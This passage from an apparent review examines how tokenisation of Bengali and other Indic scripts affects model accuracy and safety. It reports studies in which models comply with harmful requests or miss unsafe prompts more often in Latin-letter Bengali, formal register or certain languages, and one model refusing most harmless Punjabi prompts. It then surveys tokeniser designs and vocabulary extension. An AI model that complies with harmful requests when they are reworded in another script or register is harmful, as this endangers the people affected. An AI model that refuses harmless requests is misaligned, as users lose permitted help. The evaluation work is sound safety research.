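Writing Bengali in Latin letters keeps the language and content the same, but Arimbur and colleagues found that it can cut the number of tokens by about two thirds, depending on the tokeniser. If heavy splitting were the main reason for unsafe behaviour in Bengali, models should behave more safely with Latin letters, or at least no less safely.

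*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models sort 2,049 prompts into four levels of risk, with each prompt written once in Bengali script and once in Latin letters. It also tested three guard models, which are safety classifiers that check a prompt before another model answers it. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each system labelled as safe.

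| System | Bengali script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |

Llama Guard 3 is the only system in the table that missed fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bengali script. That fits the tokeniser explanation, since Llama 3's vocabulary splits Bengali script very heavily. But Qwen's tokenisers also split it heavily, with a Bengali premium of about five, and PolyGuard-Qwen missed nearly twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters. For PolyGuard-Qwen, whatever else changed outweighed any benefit from less splitting.

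The most likely other change is familiarity, because the models have probably seen less Bengali in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues provide some evidence for this with a classifier they built from MuRIL, Google's model for Indian languages. They trained several versions and scored each with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights the four risk levels equally. The version trained only on Bengali script scored 87.2 on Bengali script but 39.4 on Latin letters. The version trained only on Latin letters scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bengali script. Training on both, along with prompts that mixed Bengali with other languages, raised the scores to 87.8 on Bengali script and 84.4 on Latin letters. All the versions used the same tokeniser, so the training examples must have caused these differences.

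A translation model converted the prompts to Latin letters, and nobody checked the results. Bengali speakers spell words in many ways when they type in Latin letters, so real messages could be harder or easier to classify than these prompts. The classifier's high scores may also overstate how well it would do on other prompts, because its training and test prompts came from the same six collections.

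### Writing style can matter more than language

Models can also respond very differently to two requests in the same language and script. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) introduces BanglaSafe, a set of 879 prompts about harms in Bangladesh. The prompts vary in language, writing style and stated purpose, and 18 models gave 15,822 answers to them. Another model judged whether each answer was fully harmful, partly harmful or neither.

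| Language and style | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, institutional | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, formal | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, casual | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, institutional | 55.7% | 14.0% |

On matched prompts, the rate of partly or fully harmful answers was 17.0 percentage points higher for formal Bengali than for casual Bengali, and 13.0 points higher than for direct English. Islam and colleagues conclude that style matters more than language, but the formal and casual prompts also differ in their stated purpose, so style alone does not account for the 17 points. Tokenisation is unlikely to have caused the difference between the two styles, because both were mostly in Bengali script, with a median share of Latin letters of 2.9% in the formal prompts and 7.9% in the casual ones.

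The 13-point difference may also reflect framing, because the formal Bengali prompts had a style and purpose that the direct English prompts lacked. On matched institutional prompts, which have the same kind of framing in both languages, Bengali was only 4.4 points higher. Fully harmful answers were less common in Bengali (14.0% against 20.8%). So when the framing stays the same, the whole effect of switching to Bengali, including any effect of the tokeniser, is small in these 18 models.

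Islam and colleagues suggest that a gap in the training data is one reason for the unsafe answers. They searched 80,587 prompts from 12 public English safety datasets for 20 terms linked to harms in Bangladesh. Only one of the terms, "dowry", appeared, and it appeared once, in a context unrelated to Bangladesh. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba*, the local name for pills that contain it, never did. A model trained on such data might fail to refuse a request about *yaba* even if its tokeniser stored the word as a single token. The search does not prove that the gap caused the unsafe answers, and the gap cannot explain the difference between the formal and casual prompts, because both concern the same harms.

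Compliance can vary just as widely between languages that share a script. Baseline rates of compliance with harmful requests are 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, all written in Cyrillic. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so bytes per letter cannot explain the gap. Token counts might still differ, because Belarusian is close to Russian and can share more of its tokens than Bashkir, a Turkic language, or Tajik, a variety of Persian. But a model trained on a lot of Russian would also handle Belarusian better, and more of its safety training would carry over, so the low compliance rate in Belarusian could reflect either lighter splitting or better transfer from Russian.

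### Why zero unknown tokens does not clear the tokeniser

None of this evidence rules out a contribution from splitting, although Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) argue in *IndicSafe* that they have ruled out one form of it. They gave ten models the same 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and found that safety behaviour varied greatly by language. To check whether tokenisation was responsible, they ran 5,000 translated prompts through two tokenisers. Neither produced any unknown-token markers, so they concluded that "script coverage is not the source of safety drift".

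The two tokenisers, which averaged 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word on the prompts, belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R. These models analyse text instead of writing answers, and none of the ten models in the safety test uses either tokeniser. The ten included Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which share a vocabulary that needed 7.9 tokens per Bengali word in Bhowmik and colleagues' measurements. The check therefore provides very little evidence about how the tested models split the prompts.

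Running it on the right tokenisers would not have helped much. Byte fallback never produces an unknown-token marker, so TinyLlama's tokeniser would get a perfect score even though it needs 18 tokens for an average Odia word. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri would have needed to compare safety behaviour with how finely each tokeniser cuts text, which they acknowledge differs between the two they used.

Splitting may also have affected their results through the 200-token limit they set on every answer. At 7.9 tokens per word, a Llama model would reach that limit after about 25 Bengali words, while an English answer could run to well over 100. The judge could label an incomplete answer as ambiguous, and it gave this as a reason in its note on one published Kannada example. Odia had some of the highest rates of ambiguous answers, including 53.8% for Qwen1.5 7B and 35.4% for Llama 3.3. Some of these may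 be ordinary answers that ran out of tokens.

### When broken output looks like safety

A test that counts only harmful answers can make a model that writes nonsense look safe. Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) call this a "containment mirage" in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*. They asked five models to explain 53 Bengali insults and their English equivalents. They recorded whether each answer gave the right meaning and whether it repeated the insult, which they treated as a safety failure. Then they ran the test again with altered spellings.

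| | Normal spelling | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali: insult repeated | 92.8% | 68.7% |
| Bengali: meaning correct | 89.1% | 76.2% |
| English: insult repeated | 92.8% | 45.3% |
| English: meaning correct | 97.0% | 87.6% |

The models repeated the insult less often when spellings were altered, but that alone doesn't show they were safer. Habib and colleagues read the answers and found confusion, nonsense and formatting failures instead of deliberate refusals. They attribute this to the tokeniser failing to put the altered words back together.

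Their figures suggest that misunderstanding is only part of the explanation. In Bengali, the share of answers that repeated the insult fell by 24 percentage points, but the share with the correct meaning fell by 13. Even if every additional misunderstanding stopped a model from repeating the insult, that would explain only about half of the drop in Bengali and about a fifth of the drop in English. Many answers must have given the right meaning without repeating the word. The drop was also bigger in English, so it is doubtful that the effect is specific to Bengali script. The researchers based their explanation on reading the answers, not on token counts. Repeating an insult is also a weak sign of harm when a user has asked what it means.

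Kabir and colleagues found a clearer case when they let the six language models answer the prompts. The models complied with 35.8% of harmful requests in Bengali script and 34.0% in Latin letters, so the change of script seems to have made almost no difference. But the average hides two opposite changes:

| | Bengali script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% |
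| Average of the other four models | 35.8% | 41.1% |

Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model made for Bengali, appeared to become much safer when prompts were written in Latin letters instead of Bengali script. But they also responded appropriately to far fewer of the merely offensive prompts, which called for a useful or harmless reply. Command A+'s rate fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, and TigerLLM's from 75.8% to 32.8%. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models had failed to understand the text. Excluding these two models, compliance with harmful requests rose by about five points.

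Counting only refusals causes the opposite problem, because it treats nonsense as a failure to refuse. In this invented example, a developer gives a model 100 harmful requests in Bengali, then replaces its tokeniser so that all its answers become readable:

| | Refusals | Harmful answers | Unintelligible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tokeniser | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| New tokeniser | 80 | 20 | 0 |

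The model's tendency to comply has not changed, because one in five readable answers is harmful in both cases. The model looks much safer if the developer counts only refusals, and more dangerous if they count only harmful answers. They need to count unreadable answers as well to see that the tendency is the same, but they also need to know that users now face more harmful answers than before.

Few tests clearly separate refusals, harmful answers and useless answers. The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues report do not show how many of the other answers were harmful and how many were useless. None of BanglaSafe's four labels is specifically for unintelligible text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do have a label for unclear answers, but it also covers partial refusals. Their other labels overlap too. For example, an appropriate refusal fits both the label for safe answers and the label for refusals.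 Their judge's instructions also class factually wrong answers as unsafe, so a model that simply knows less in Odia could seem more dangerous in Odia. In Habib and colleagues' work, gpt-oss-120b returned nothing for 78 of 100 insults that it had to rate. The researchers counted these empty outputs as refusals, although a technical failure could also produce an empty output.

Safety tests also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless Punjabi prompts in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's test, which included simple factual questions.

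Automatic judges add another source of error. Islam and colleagues compared their judge with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was 0.014. They attribute this to a difference in strictness, because Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of answers as unsafe, about the share that their judge rated fully harmful. But if strictness were the only difference, every answer that Llama Guard 4 flagged would also be among the 53.6% that the judge rated partly or fully harmful, and kappa would be about 0.27. The two systems must therefore have flagged largely different answers.

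## How can a new tokeniser treat scripts more evenly?

Even if heavy splitting had no effect on accuracy or safety, it would still make Bengali slower and more expensive to use than English. Developers have the most freedom to reduce splitting before they train a model. They can enlarge the vocabulary, change how BPE chooses its merges, cut words in different places, or do without a vocabulary. Researchers have measured how much most of these changes reduce the number of tokens, but few have trained a model to check whether it gives better answers.

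### Larger vocabularies

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, trained tokenisers on 30 languages, including Bengali, and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens for the same text and rises towards 1 as the counts move apart. For two languages, the formula reduces to:

Gini = difference between the token counts ÷ (2 × their sum)

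Llama 3's Bengali premium of 5.5 would give 0.35, and GPT-4o's 1.72 would give 0.13. Values calculated across 30 languages are lower because many of the languages have similar token counts.

With ordinary BPE, doubling the vocabulary from 128,000 to 256,000 entries cut the average sentence from about 38 tokens to 34. The Gini coefficient fell only from 0.067 to 0.056, so the extra entries shortened sentences in most languages but didn't make token counts much more even between them.

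The price is a longer list of embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary entries. Suppose a model has three billion parameters and each vector has 3,072 numbers:

extra parameters = 128,000 extra entries × 3,072 ≈ 393 million

Some models store a second vector for each entry, which they use to score the next token. In that case, the extra entries add 786 million parameters, about a quarter of the model's original size. The model also must calculate 128,000 more scores every time it writes a token.

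Arnett and colleagues found that token counts differed less between languages when each language had its own vocabulary size. They fitted a curve to each language's token counts at different vocabulary sizes, used it to estimate the size at which the FLORES sentences should take 56,000 tokens, and trained a new tokeniser of that size. The variance between languages was 85% lower than in a comparison group with fixed sizes. That figure may overstate the improvement, because the comparison group contained 388 tokenisers for 97 languages and so probably mixed several vocabulary sizes, which would increase its variance. Each tokeniser also covered only one language, so a multilingual model would need to combine them. The researchers did not train any language models with these tokenisers.

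### Balanced training text

Another option is to keep the vocabulary the same size and give small languages a larger share of the text that BPE learns from. When Foroutan and colleagues used the same number of documents for every language, the Gini coefficient of ordinary BPE fell from 0.067 to 0.051, and the average sentence needed about 2% fewer tokens.

The gain was modest partly because their "unbalanced" text was already fairly even. They had set each language's share with a common formula:

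share ∝ (amount of text)^(1/3.3)

Under this formula, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about eight times the share. A tokeniser trained on the web's natural mixture would benefit more from balancing.

Foroutan and colleagues point out that balancing also fits the tokeniser to an artificial mixture of languages, which can split text in the most common languages into more tokens. Encoding text in fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a better model, either. When Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut gave small languages a larger share, their models predicted those languages less well.

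Balancing languages is easier when a tokeniser covers only a few. *BHARATI* (Kumaresan, Muruganantham and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries for English and six Indian languages, including Kannada but not Bengali. It was built from 56 to 136 megabytes of text per language. Test sentences in the Indian languages took about 25% fewer tokens than with the tokeniser of mBART-50, a translation model for 50 languages.

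Those 490 sentences came from traditional Indian learning, the field the tokeniser was built for. The tokeniser stores some of that field's technical terms as single tokens, so ordinary text would probably gain less. Kumaresan and colleagues also report lower training loss in small models, but training loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are correct.

### Choosing merges for the worst-served language

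Parity-Aware BPE changes the rule that picks each merge, so that the largest languages no longer win most of the time. It needs training text labelled by language and a small set of sentences translated into every language. It repeats four steps:

1. Encode the translated sentences with the merges learned so far.
2. Find the language that needs the most tokens.
3. Find the most frequent pair in that language's training text.
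4. Make this pair a new token and apply the merge to all languages.

Once the vocabulary is complete, the tokeniser encodes new text in the same way as ordinary BPE.

The three Bengali words from the earlier byte example show the difference. Suppose the training text contains না ("no") 6 times, নদী ("river") 3 times and দিন ("day") twice, and each English equivalent ten times as often. The translated set contains each word once in each language, for a total of 10 bytes in English and 24 in Bengali. The tokeniser has room for five merges.

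| Round | English tokens before merge | Bengali tokens before merge | Parity-Aware merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 | E0 + A6 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | E0 A6 + A8, which makes ন |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | ন + E0 A6 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | ন E0 A6 + BE, which makes না |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | ন E0 A6 + A6, which makes নদ |

In round 5, four pairs tie with three occurrences each, and the first is merged. Bengali then needs 10 tokens, the same as English, and later merges would roughly alternate between the two languages.

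Ordinary BPE would use all five merges on English, one for "No" and four for "river". This is because each of these pairs occurs at least 30 times, while the most frequent Bengali pair occurs 24 times.

| | English tokens, translated set | Bengali tokens, translated set | All tokens in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 5 | 24 | 231 |
| Parity-Aware BPE | 10 | 10 | 358 |

English text needs twice as many tokens as with ordinary BPE, and the mostly English training text becomes 55% longer. The loss is so large because there are only five merges. In a real vocabulary, the merges English loses are mostly for rarer words.

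The published results cover several combinations of training text, vocabulary size and number of languages. FineWeb2 and mC4 are collections of web text.

| Training text | Languages | Entries | Gini, ordinary | Gini, Parity-Aware | Tokens per sentence, ordinary | Tokens per sentence, Parity-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 30 | 128k | 0.064 | 0.007 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| mC4 | 30 | 128k | 0.067 | 0.027 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
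| mC4 | 30 | 256k | 0.056 | 0.028 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| mC4 | 60 | 128k | 0.144 | 0.083 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline figure, an 89% fall in inequality, comes from the first row. In the other rows, inequality fell by 42% to 60%, and with 60 languages the average sentence became about 5% longer.

The average is almost unchanged, so some languages need more tokens and others need fewer. English probably needs more, but the paper plots the results by language without giving a number for English. With a Gini coefficient of 0.007, an English sentence must take roughly 36 tokens, like a sentence in any other language.

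A hybrid version limits this loss by learning the first half of the merges in the ordinary way and the second half with the parity rule. With 256,000 entries, it had a Gini coefficient of 0.026. Its first 128,000 merges are ordinary, so English should need no more tokens than with an ordinary vocabulary of half the size. The burden then shifts from English users to the model's developers, because the larger vocabulary needs more embeddings.

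The parity rule can keep choosing the same language. BPE cannot merge across the boundaries set by pre-tokenisation, so a language may remain the worst served however many merges it receives. Under GPT-2's pattern, for example, চন্দ্র can never take fewer than five tokens. Foroutan and colleagues therefore tested a version that skips a language if it has received too many of the last 100 merges. This stops the rule from wasting merges on that language, but only a better pre-tokenisation pattern can remove the inequality.

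The method needs little translated text. The Gini coefficient was 0.014 with 100 sentences and 0.007 with 997, against 0.064 for ordinary BPE. When Arnett and colleagues learned the merges from translated text, token counts changed by only about 1%, and most of that change came from the smallest vocabulary. Translations seem to be far more useful for deciding which language should get the next merge than for learning the merges.

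Foroutan and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to see whether fairer token counts affect answers. They tested ordinary BPE and two hybrid versions on 12 benchmarks, but did not test the pure parity rule. The table gives average accuracy for five of the 22 languages.

| | Ordinary BPE | Hybrid | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0% | 44.2% | 35.5% |
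| Persian | 42.8% | 39.2% | 25.0% |
| Hindi | 33.9% | 33.9% | 30.6% |
| Telugu | 32.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Bengali | 25.0% | 23.5% | 25.0% |

Accuracy rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two, and most of the changes were within the margin of error. English lost no accuracy. The Bengali result can't be used to judge the tokeniser, because all the models did about as well as guessing. Models using ordinary BPE predicted a few languages much worse than the rest, measured per byte, but the hybrid models did not. So, at least for small models, the method made token counts fairer and prediction more even across languages without clearly changing the accuracy of answers.

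### Keeping characters and word parts together

BPE splits words without regard to meaning. *MorphTok* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Hindi word खुलता (*khulata*, "opens"), which consists of the root *khul* and the ending *ta*. BPE split it into *khu*, which means nothing, and *lata*, which means "climber". The paper tests two remedies for Hindi and Marathi.

The simpler one, Constrained BPE, attaches every vowel sign to the character before it before merging begins, so a vowel sign can never become a token by itself. In 1,024 Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1's tokeniser produced 12,330 tokens that were only a vowel sign, Gemma 2's produced 2,157 and Sarvam-1's 325. The constraint also saves merges, since ordinary BPE used 861 of its first 8,000 just to attach vowel signs.

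The effect on length was small. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, fell by 1.7% with 8,000 merges, from 1.271 to 1.250, and by 0.3% with 32,000. A Hindi-only vocabulary with 32,000 merges already averages 1.10 tokens per word, which leaves little room for improvement.

The other remedy splits words into meaningful parts before BPE runs. Language experts helped to build a dictionary that lists the parts of about 54,000 Hindi words and 58,000 Marathi words. Some words change their sounds where the parts meet. *Suryodaya* ("sunrise"), for instance, combines *surya* ("sun") and *udaya* ("rise"), but cutting the written word in two cannot produce both. The dictionary therefore replaces the word with its parts. This loses the original spelling unless another program can restore it, which is a serious drawback for a model that has to generate text. In the translation tests, Brahma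 and colleagues applied the splits only to the model's input.

Experts rated how 100 words were split on a scale of 1 to 4, and the average rose from 2.56 with ordinary BPE to 3.16 with the dictionary. The researchers then trained translation models and scored them with chrF2, a measure out of 100 of how closely a translation's characters match those of a reference translation.

| | Hindi to Marathi, 16k merges | Hindi to Marathi, 32k merges | Marathi to Hindi, 16k merges | Marathi to Hindi, 32k merges |
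|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 37.7 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| Dictionary, then BPE | 36.5 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| Constrained BPE | 37.3 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 37.6 |

Splits that looked much better to experts brought no reliable gain in translation. The dictionary raised two scores and lowered two. Constrained BPE raised three, by at most 1.5 points. For comparison, changing the number of merges moved ordinary BPE's Hindi-to-Marathi score by 2.5 points. People who rated the translations from 1 to 5 also found almost no difference. The dictionary raised their average rating from 1.98 to 2.06 in one direction and lowered it from 2.85 to 2.81 in the other.

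Brahma and colleagues report a larger gain in a Hindi language model, whose perplexity fell from 350 to 225 with the dictionary. But perplexities are not comparable when the tokens differ, and the dictionary also changes the text. Bits per byte of the original text would have been a fairer measure.

A similar tokeniser for Bengali did worse than ordinary BPE. *Evaluating Subword Tokenization Techniques for Bengali* (Patwary and Al Noman, 2025) introduced BengaliBPE, which starts from written characters instead of bytes or code points and allows merges only where they fit Bengali word structure. The paper compared it with two standard BPE programs on 327,126 news articles in eight categories. The target vocabulary for all three was 24,000 entries.

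| | Tokens per article | Articles encoded per second | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face BPE | 262 | 777 | 0.908 |
| SentencePiece BPE | 271 | 1,708 | 0.907 |
| BengaliBPE | 536 | 366 | 0.885 |

BengaliBPE produced twice as many tokens and sorted the articles slightly less accurately. Starting from larger units should produce fewer tokens, so the limits on merging probably caused the increase. Patwary and Al Noman argue that the finer pieces show more of a word's structure and could help a neural model, but they didn't train one. Their classifier counts how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, so it cannot use the structure inside a word as a language model might.

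The example in the BengaliBPE paper only partly supports the claim that the tokeniser splits words better. BengaliBPE divides ভাষাভাষীরা ("speakers of a language") into three meaningful parts, but so does SentencePiece. BengaliBPE also cuts গর্বিত ("proud"), which SentencePiece keeps whole, into গর and বিত. That cut falls in the middle of র্বি, which current Unicode rules treat as one character.

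### Merging across spaces

SuperBPE removes the rule that a token must end at a space, so BPE can merge a common phrase such as "of the" into one token. This should help most in languages that use many short words.

Arnett and colleagues trained SuperBPE tokenisers with vocabularies of more than 64,000 entries, again for one language at a time. At every size, these tokenisers produced fewer tokens on average than ordinary BPE, and token counts varied less between languages. But languages with more spaces still differed significantly from the rest at all sizes but one. The researchers predict that choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language would reduce the remaining variance by about three quarters, but they did not train those tokenisers.

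Longer tokens may have two drawbacks. They are rarer, so 300 megabytes of training text may be too little to choose them well. A model also does a fixed amount of computation per token, so longer tokens leave less computation for each word. Arnett and colleagues raise both concerns, but they did not train any language models, so they could not test the second.

### Models that read bytes

A developer can also skip merges and train a model on single bytes from the start. ByT5 works this way, and BanglaByT5 applies the design to Bengali. The vocabulary shrinks to 256 byte values and a few special tokens. If each token's vector has 3,072 numbers, the byte values need less than a million parameters, compared with 393 million for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

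A byte model still needs three bytes for each Bengali letter in UTF-8. On the prompts that Bhowmik and colleagues measured, its Bengali premium would be about 2.6. This is half of Llama 3's premium, but only because using bytes makes the English prompts nearly five times as long and the Bengali prompts more than twice as long. Compared with Tekken, bytes make the Bengali prompts over four times as long and hardly change the premium.

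Some evidence suggests that bytes help with tasks that depend on spelling. When Brahma and colleagues trained models to split Hindi and Marathi words into parts, the byte model ByT5 did better than mT5, a similar model with an ordinary tokeniser. This narrow test doesn't show that a byte model would answer Bengali questions better. Alqahtani and colleagues argue that using bytes shifts the design problem to the model, which then has to learn which bytes belong together.

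The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation by grouping bytes into patches of different lengths. It sets patch boundaries by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next byte is, so that predictable bytes can share a patch. This could suit Bengali, where the first two bytes of a letter are easy to predict. But Foroutan and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether such models treat languages evenly. The text also remains UTF-8, so the model must still produce three correct bytes for each Bengali letter.

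Other methods change the byte encoding. Arnett and colleagues describe MYTE, which assigns unused byte codes to common word parts. MYTE makes encoded text lengths more equal across languages, but it needs a list of those parts. They also describe an encoding by Land and Arnett that uses the same number of units for every Unicode character. That would remove the penalty for Bengali letters, but translations of the same text would still need different numbers of characters.

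*Bit-level BPE*, by Moon and colleagues, keeps an ordinary vocabulary and shortens only the characters that it has to spell in bytes. It regroups the 24 bits of a three-byte character into pieces of six, nine and nine bits. The researchers designed it for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but the Bengali letter চ shows how it works:

11100000 10100110 10011010 → 111000 | 001010011 | 010011010

Neighbouring characters often share the six-bit piece, so the tokeniser writes it once and writes a new one only when it changes. All Bengali letters share the same piece because they begin with the byte E0. The 18 bytes of চন্দ্র would become 13 tokens, one for the shared piece and two for each of the six code points.

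In the tests, whole training texts became only 0.8% to 3.1% shorter, because the vocabulary already covered many characters. The method needed 259 extra vocabulary entries. Translations from Japanese into Korean improved from 19.0 to 24.6 on BLEU, a score based on matching words, but fell slightly, from 35.8 to 35.5, on a score based on matching characters. Much of the BLEU gain may come from the sharp drop in outputs that could not be decoded. The translations into Chinese and Japanese were too poor for a useful comparison.

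For Bengali, a simpler change would save more. The Bengali block has room for only 128 code points, so a tokeniser that starts from characters could give each one its own entry. This would add about 0.4 million parameters in the three-billion-parameter example. চন্দ্র would then take at most six tokens, even with no Bengali merges, and no token in ordinary Bengali text would be incomplete.

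## What can be done for a model that is already trained?

Few people who need a model to work in Bengali can train a new one. A developer who has an existing model's weights can add tokens to its vocabulary, and usually then trains it further. Someone who can use a model only through a company's service can change how it generates text, translate the prompts, or choose another model.

### Why nobody can simply swap the tokeniser

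A model receives each token only as its number in the vocabulary. It uses the number to look up a vector, and all later layers work with that vector. Suppose token 5,000 is "river" in the old tokeniser and "Tuesday" in the new one. If the new tokeniser replaced the old one, the model would look up the vector for "river" whenever a user wrote "Tuesday", and when it output the token for "river", the user would see "Tuesday".

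Giving the new tokens new vectors doesn't solve the problem at once, because the model reaches much of its knowledge through the old tokens. *One Byte, One Token* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that was converted to single bytes. After the first stage of retraining, the model correctly answered questions about 6 of 12 technical terms when asked in Chinese. It got all 12 right when the question also gave the English term in brackets, so it still had the knowledge but often couldn't reach it from the Chinese word. Further training largely repaired this link but did not fully restore other knowledge. Accuracy on questions about which Chinese characters sound alike fell from 96.5% in the original model to 57.5% in the finished byte model.

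Replacing the whole vocabulary worked for the Bengali version of the speech model Moonshine, which only had to write Bengali. A chat model also has to keep working in English and other languages, so developers more often use vocabulary extension, which keeps the old tokens and adds new ones.

### Choosing the new tokens

Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues extended a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for Hindi in *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026). Only 1,569 of its 131,072 vocabulary entries contained Devanagari characters. The researchers added 25,600 Hindi tokens from Nanda, a Hindi model based on Llama 3, and the average number of tokens per Hindi word fell from 1.95 to 1.25.

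A developer without such a list usually selects new tokens by frequency, by continuing BPE on text in the new language. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) instead looked for words that a model already puts together internally. They ran a split word through the model, took a vector from one of its layers and inserted it into a prompt to repeat a word. If the model then wrote the whole word, they added it to the vocabulary and converted that vector into the word's starting vector. For example, one tokeniser splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", but the model had formed "Lay" by the first layer and the full name by the fifth.

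On five heavily split languages, this method gave a better balance of token savings and accuracy than choosing tokens by frequency. When Mehta and colleagues used more text, choosing by frequency saved somewhat more tokens, but accuracy fell by over 60% in some languages. The researchers adjusted only the tokens' vectors and used at most 20,000 pieces of text per language, so these results apply to extension with little training. They tested topic classification and reading comprehension, which are poor measures of how well a model writes. The 14 languages in the study included Hindi, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese, but not Bengali.

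Pre-tokenisation can make new tokens useless. If its pattern separates a Bengali vowel sign from its consonant, the tokeniser will never produce a token that contains both. The developer must also change the pattern, or have the software look for the new tokens before applying it.

### Setting their starting vectors

The simplest method gives every new token the average of all existing vectors. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses it for Amharic and Tigrinya because random vectors could destabilise training. However, all the new tokens start with the same vector, so the model has to learn every difference between them.

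Averaging the vectors of a token's old pieces keeps more information. Suppose the old tokeniser splits নদী ("river") into ন and দী, with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). The new token for the whole word starts at their average, (2, 2). This average has a length of 2.83, compared with 3.16 for each old vector, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. Joshi and colleagues therefore scaled the new input vectors to the typical length of existing Hindi tokens. They gave longer pieces more weight when averaging the separate vectors used to score the next token. দী has two of the word's three code points, so it would count twice as much as ন.

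They compared more than 20 versions by validation loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

| Starting vectors | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Average of all Devanagari tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Average of five tokens with similar meanings | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Average of the token's pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| The same, weighted by length | 7.22 | 2.82 |
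| Scaled average for input, length-weighted for output | 7.26 | 2.72 |

Most of the improvement came from using the token's own pieces, and the refinements added little. The version with the lowest loss before training was not the best after 50 steps, so a developer should run a short training trial before choosing. Scaling the output vectors as well raised the starting loss to 17.62, probably because it inflated the new tokens' scores.

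### Continued training

Joshi and colleagues then trained all the model's parameters on roughly 50 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English, and tracked its progress with MILU, a test of knowledge about India. After 500 steps, the model with the best starting vectors scored 57.0% in Hindi, compared with 32.0% for a model that started from the average of all tokens. After the full 7,000 steps, the first model scored 63.8% in Hindi and 74.4% in English, close to the original model's 63.6% and 74.8%.

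The extension reduced the number of tokens needed for Hindi text by 35.9% and made the tests run 24.5% faster, but it didn't make the model noticeably better at Hindi. The original model had no additional training, so the comparison doesn't show how training on the same Hindi text would have affected it with the old tokeniser. Extending a vocabulary like Llama 3's, which needs nearly eight tokens per Bengali word, could save far more tokens in Bengali, but the model would also have to relearn more of the language.

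### Checking what the model has lost

A developer should test languages that were not in the new training text as well as those that were. Joshi and colleagues report that their model's scores in other languages changed by no more than the margin of error, whereas the byte model, after training on Chinese and English alone, lost its ability in about half of the 22 languages tested.

Changing a trained model's tokeniser to suit a new language may weaken its refusals, and accuracy tests won't reveal this. Continued training on ordinary text may weaken what the model learned in safety training, and a new token for a harmful word never occurred in that training, though neither proves that refusals will weaken. To check, a developer can give the old and new versions the same harmful and harmless requests, in English and in the new language, and count refusals, harmful answers and unintelligible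 answers separately. If the new version refuses fewer harmful requests, it needs more safety training with the new tokeniser.

### Adding only the missing characters

Churchill and Skiena tried a much smaller change, with no further training. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a token for each character that its vocabulary lacked, so that the model would read each of those characters as one token instead of several.

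They tested several ways to calculate the new vectors. Some averaged the pieces after they had passed through part of the model, then searched for an input vector that would produce a similar result. The simplest method, averaging the input vectors of the pieces, worked best on average.

To see whether the model still understood the text, the researchers ran FLORES-200 sentences through it, once with the old tokens and once with the new ones. They averaged the last layer's vectors for each version and calculated the cosine between the two averages, which is 1 if the averages point in the same direction.

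| Language | Share of tokens that were new | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (traditional) | 93% | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 78% | 0.87 |
| Telugu | 84% | 0.77 |
| Bengali | 84% | 0.72 |
| Amharic | 79% | 0.62 |

A similarity of 0.72 is hard to interpret. Churchill and Skiena point out that even 0.999 would mean nothing if the model gave all sentences nearly the same vector, and they did not test whether the model could still answer questions. But the Bengali result is clearly worse than the Chinese one, and shared bytes are a possible reason. If the old pieces are E0 A6 and a final byte, every letter that begins with E0 A6 gets half of its vector from the vector for E0 A6, so these letters start out too similar. Churchill and Skiena suggest that Chinese characters are less affected because their pieces are more distinct.

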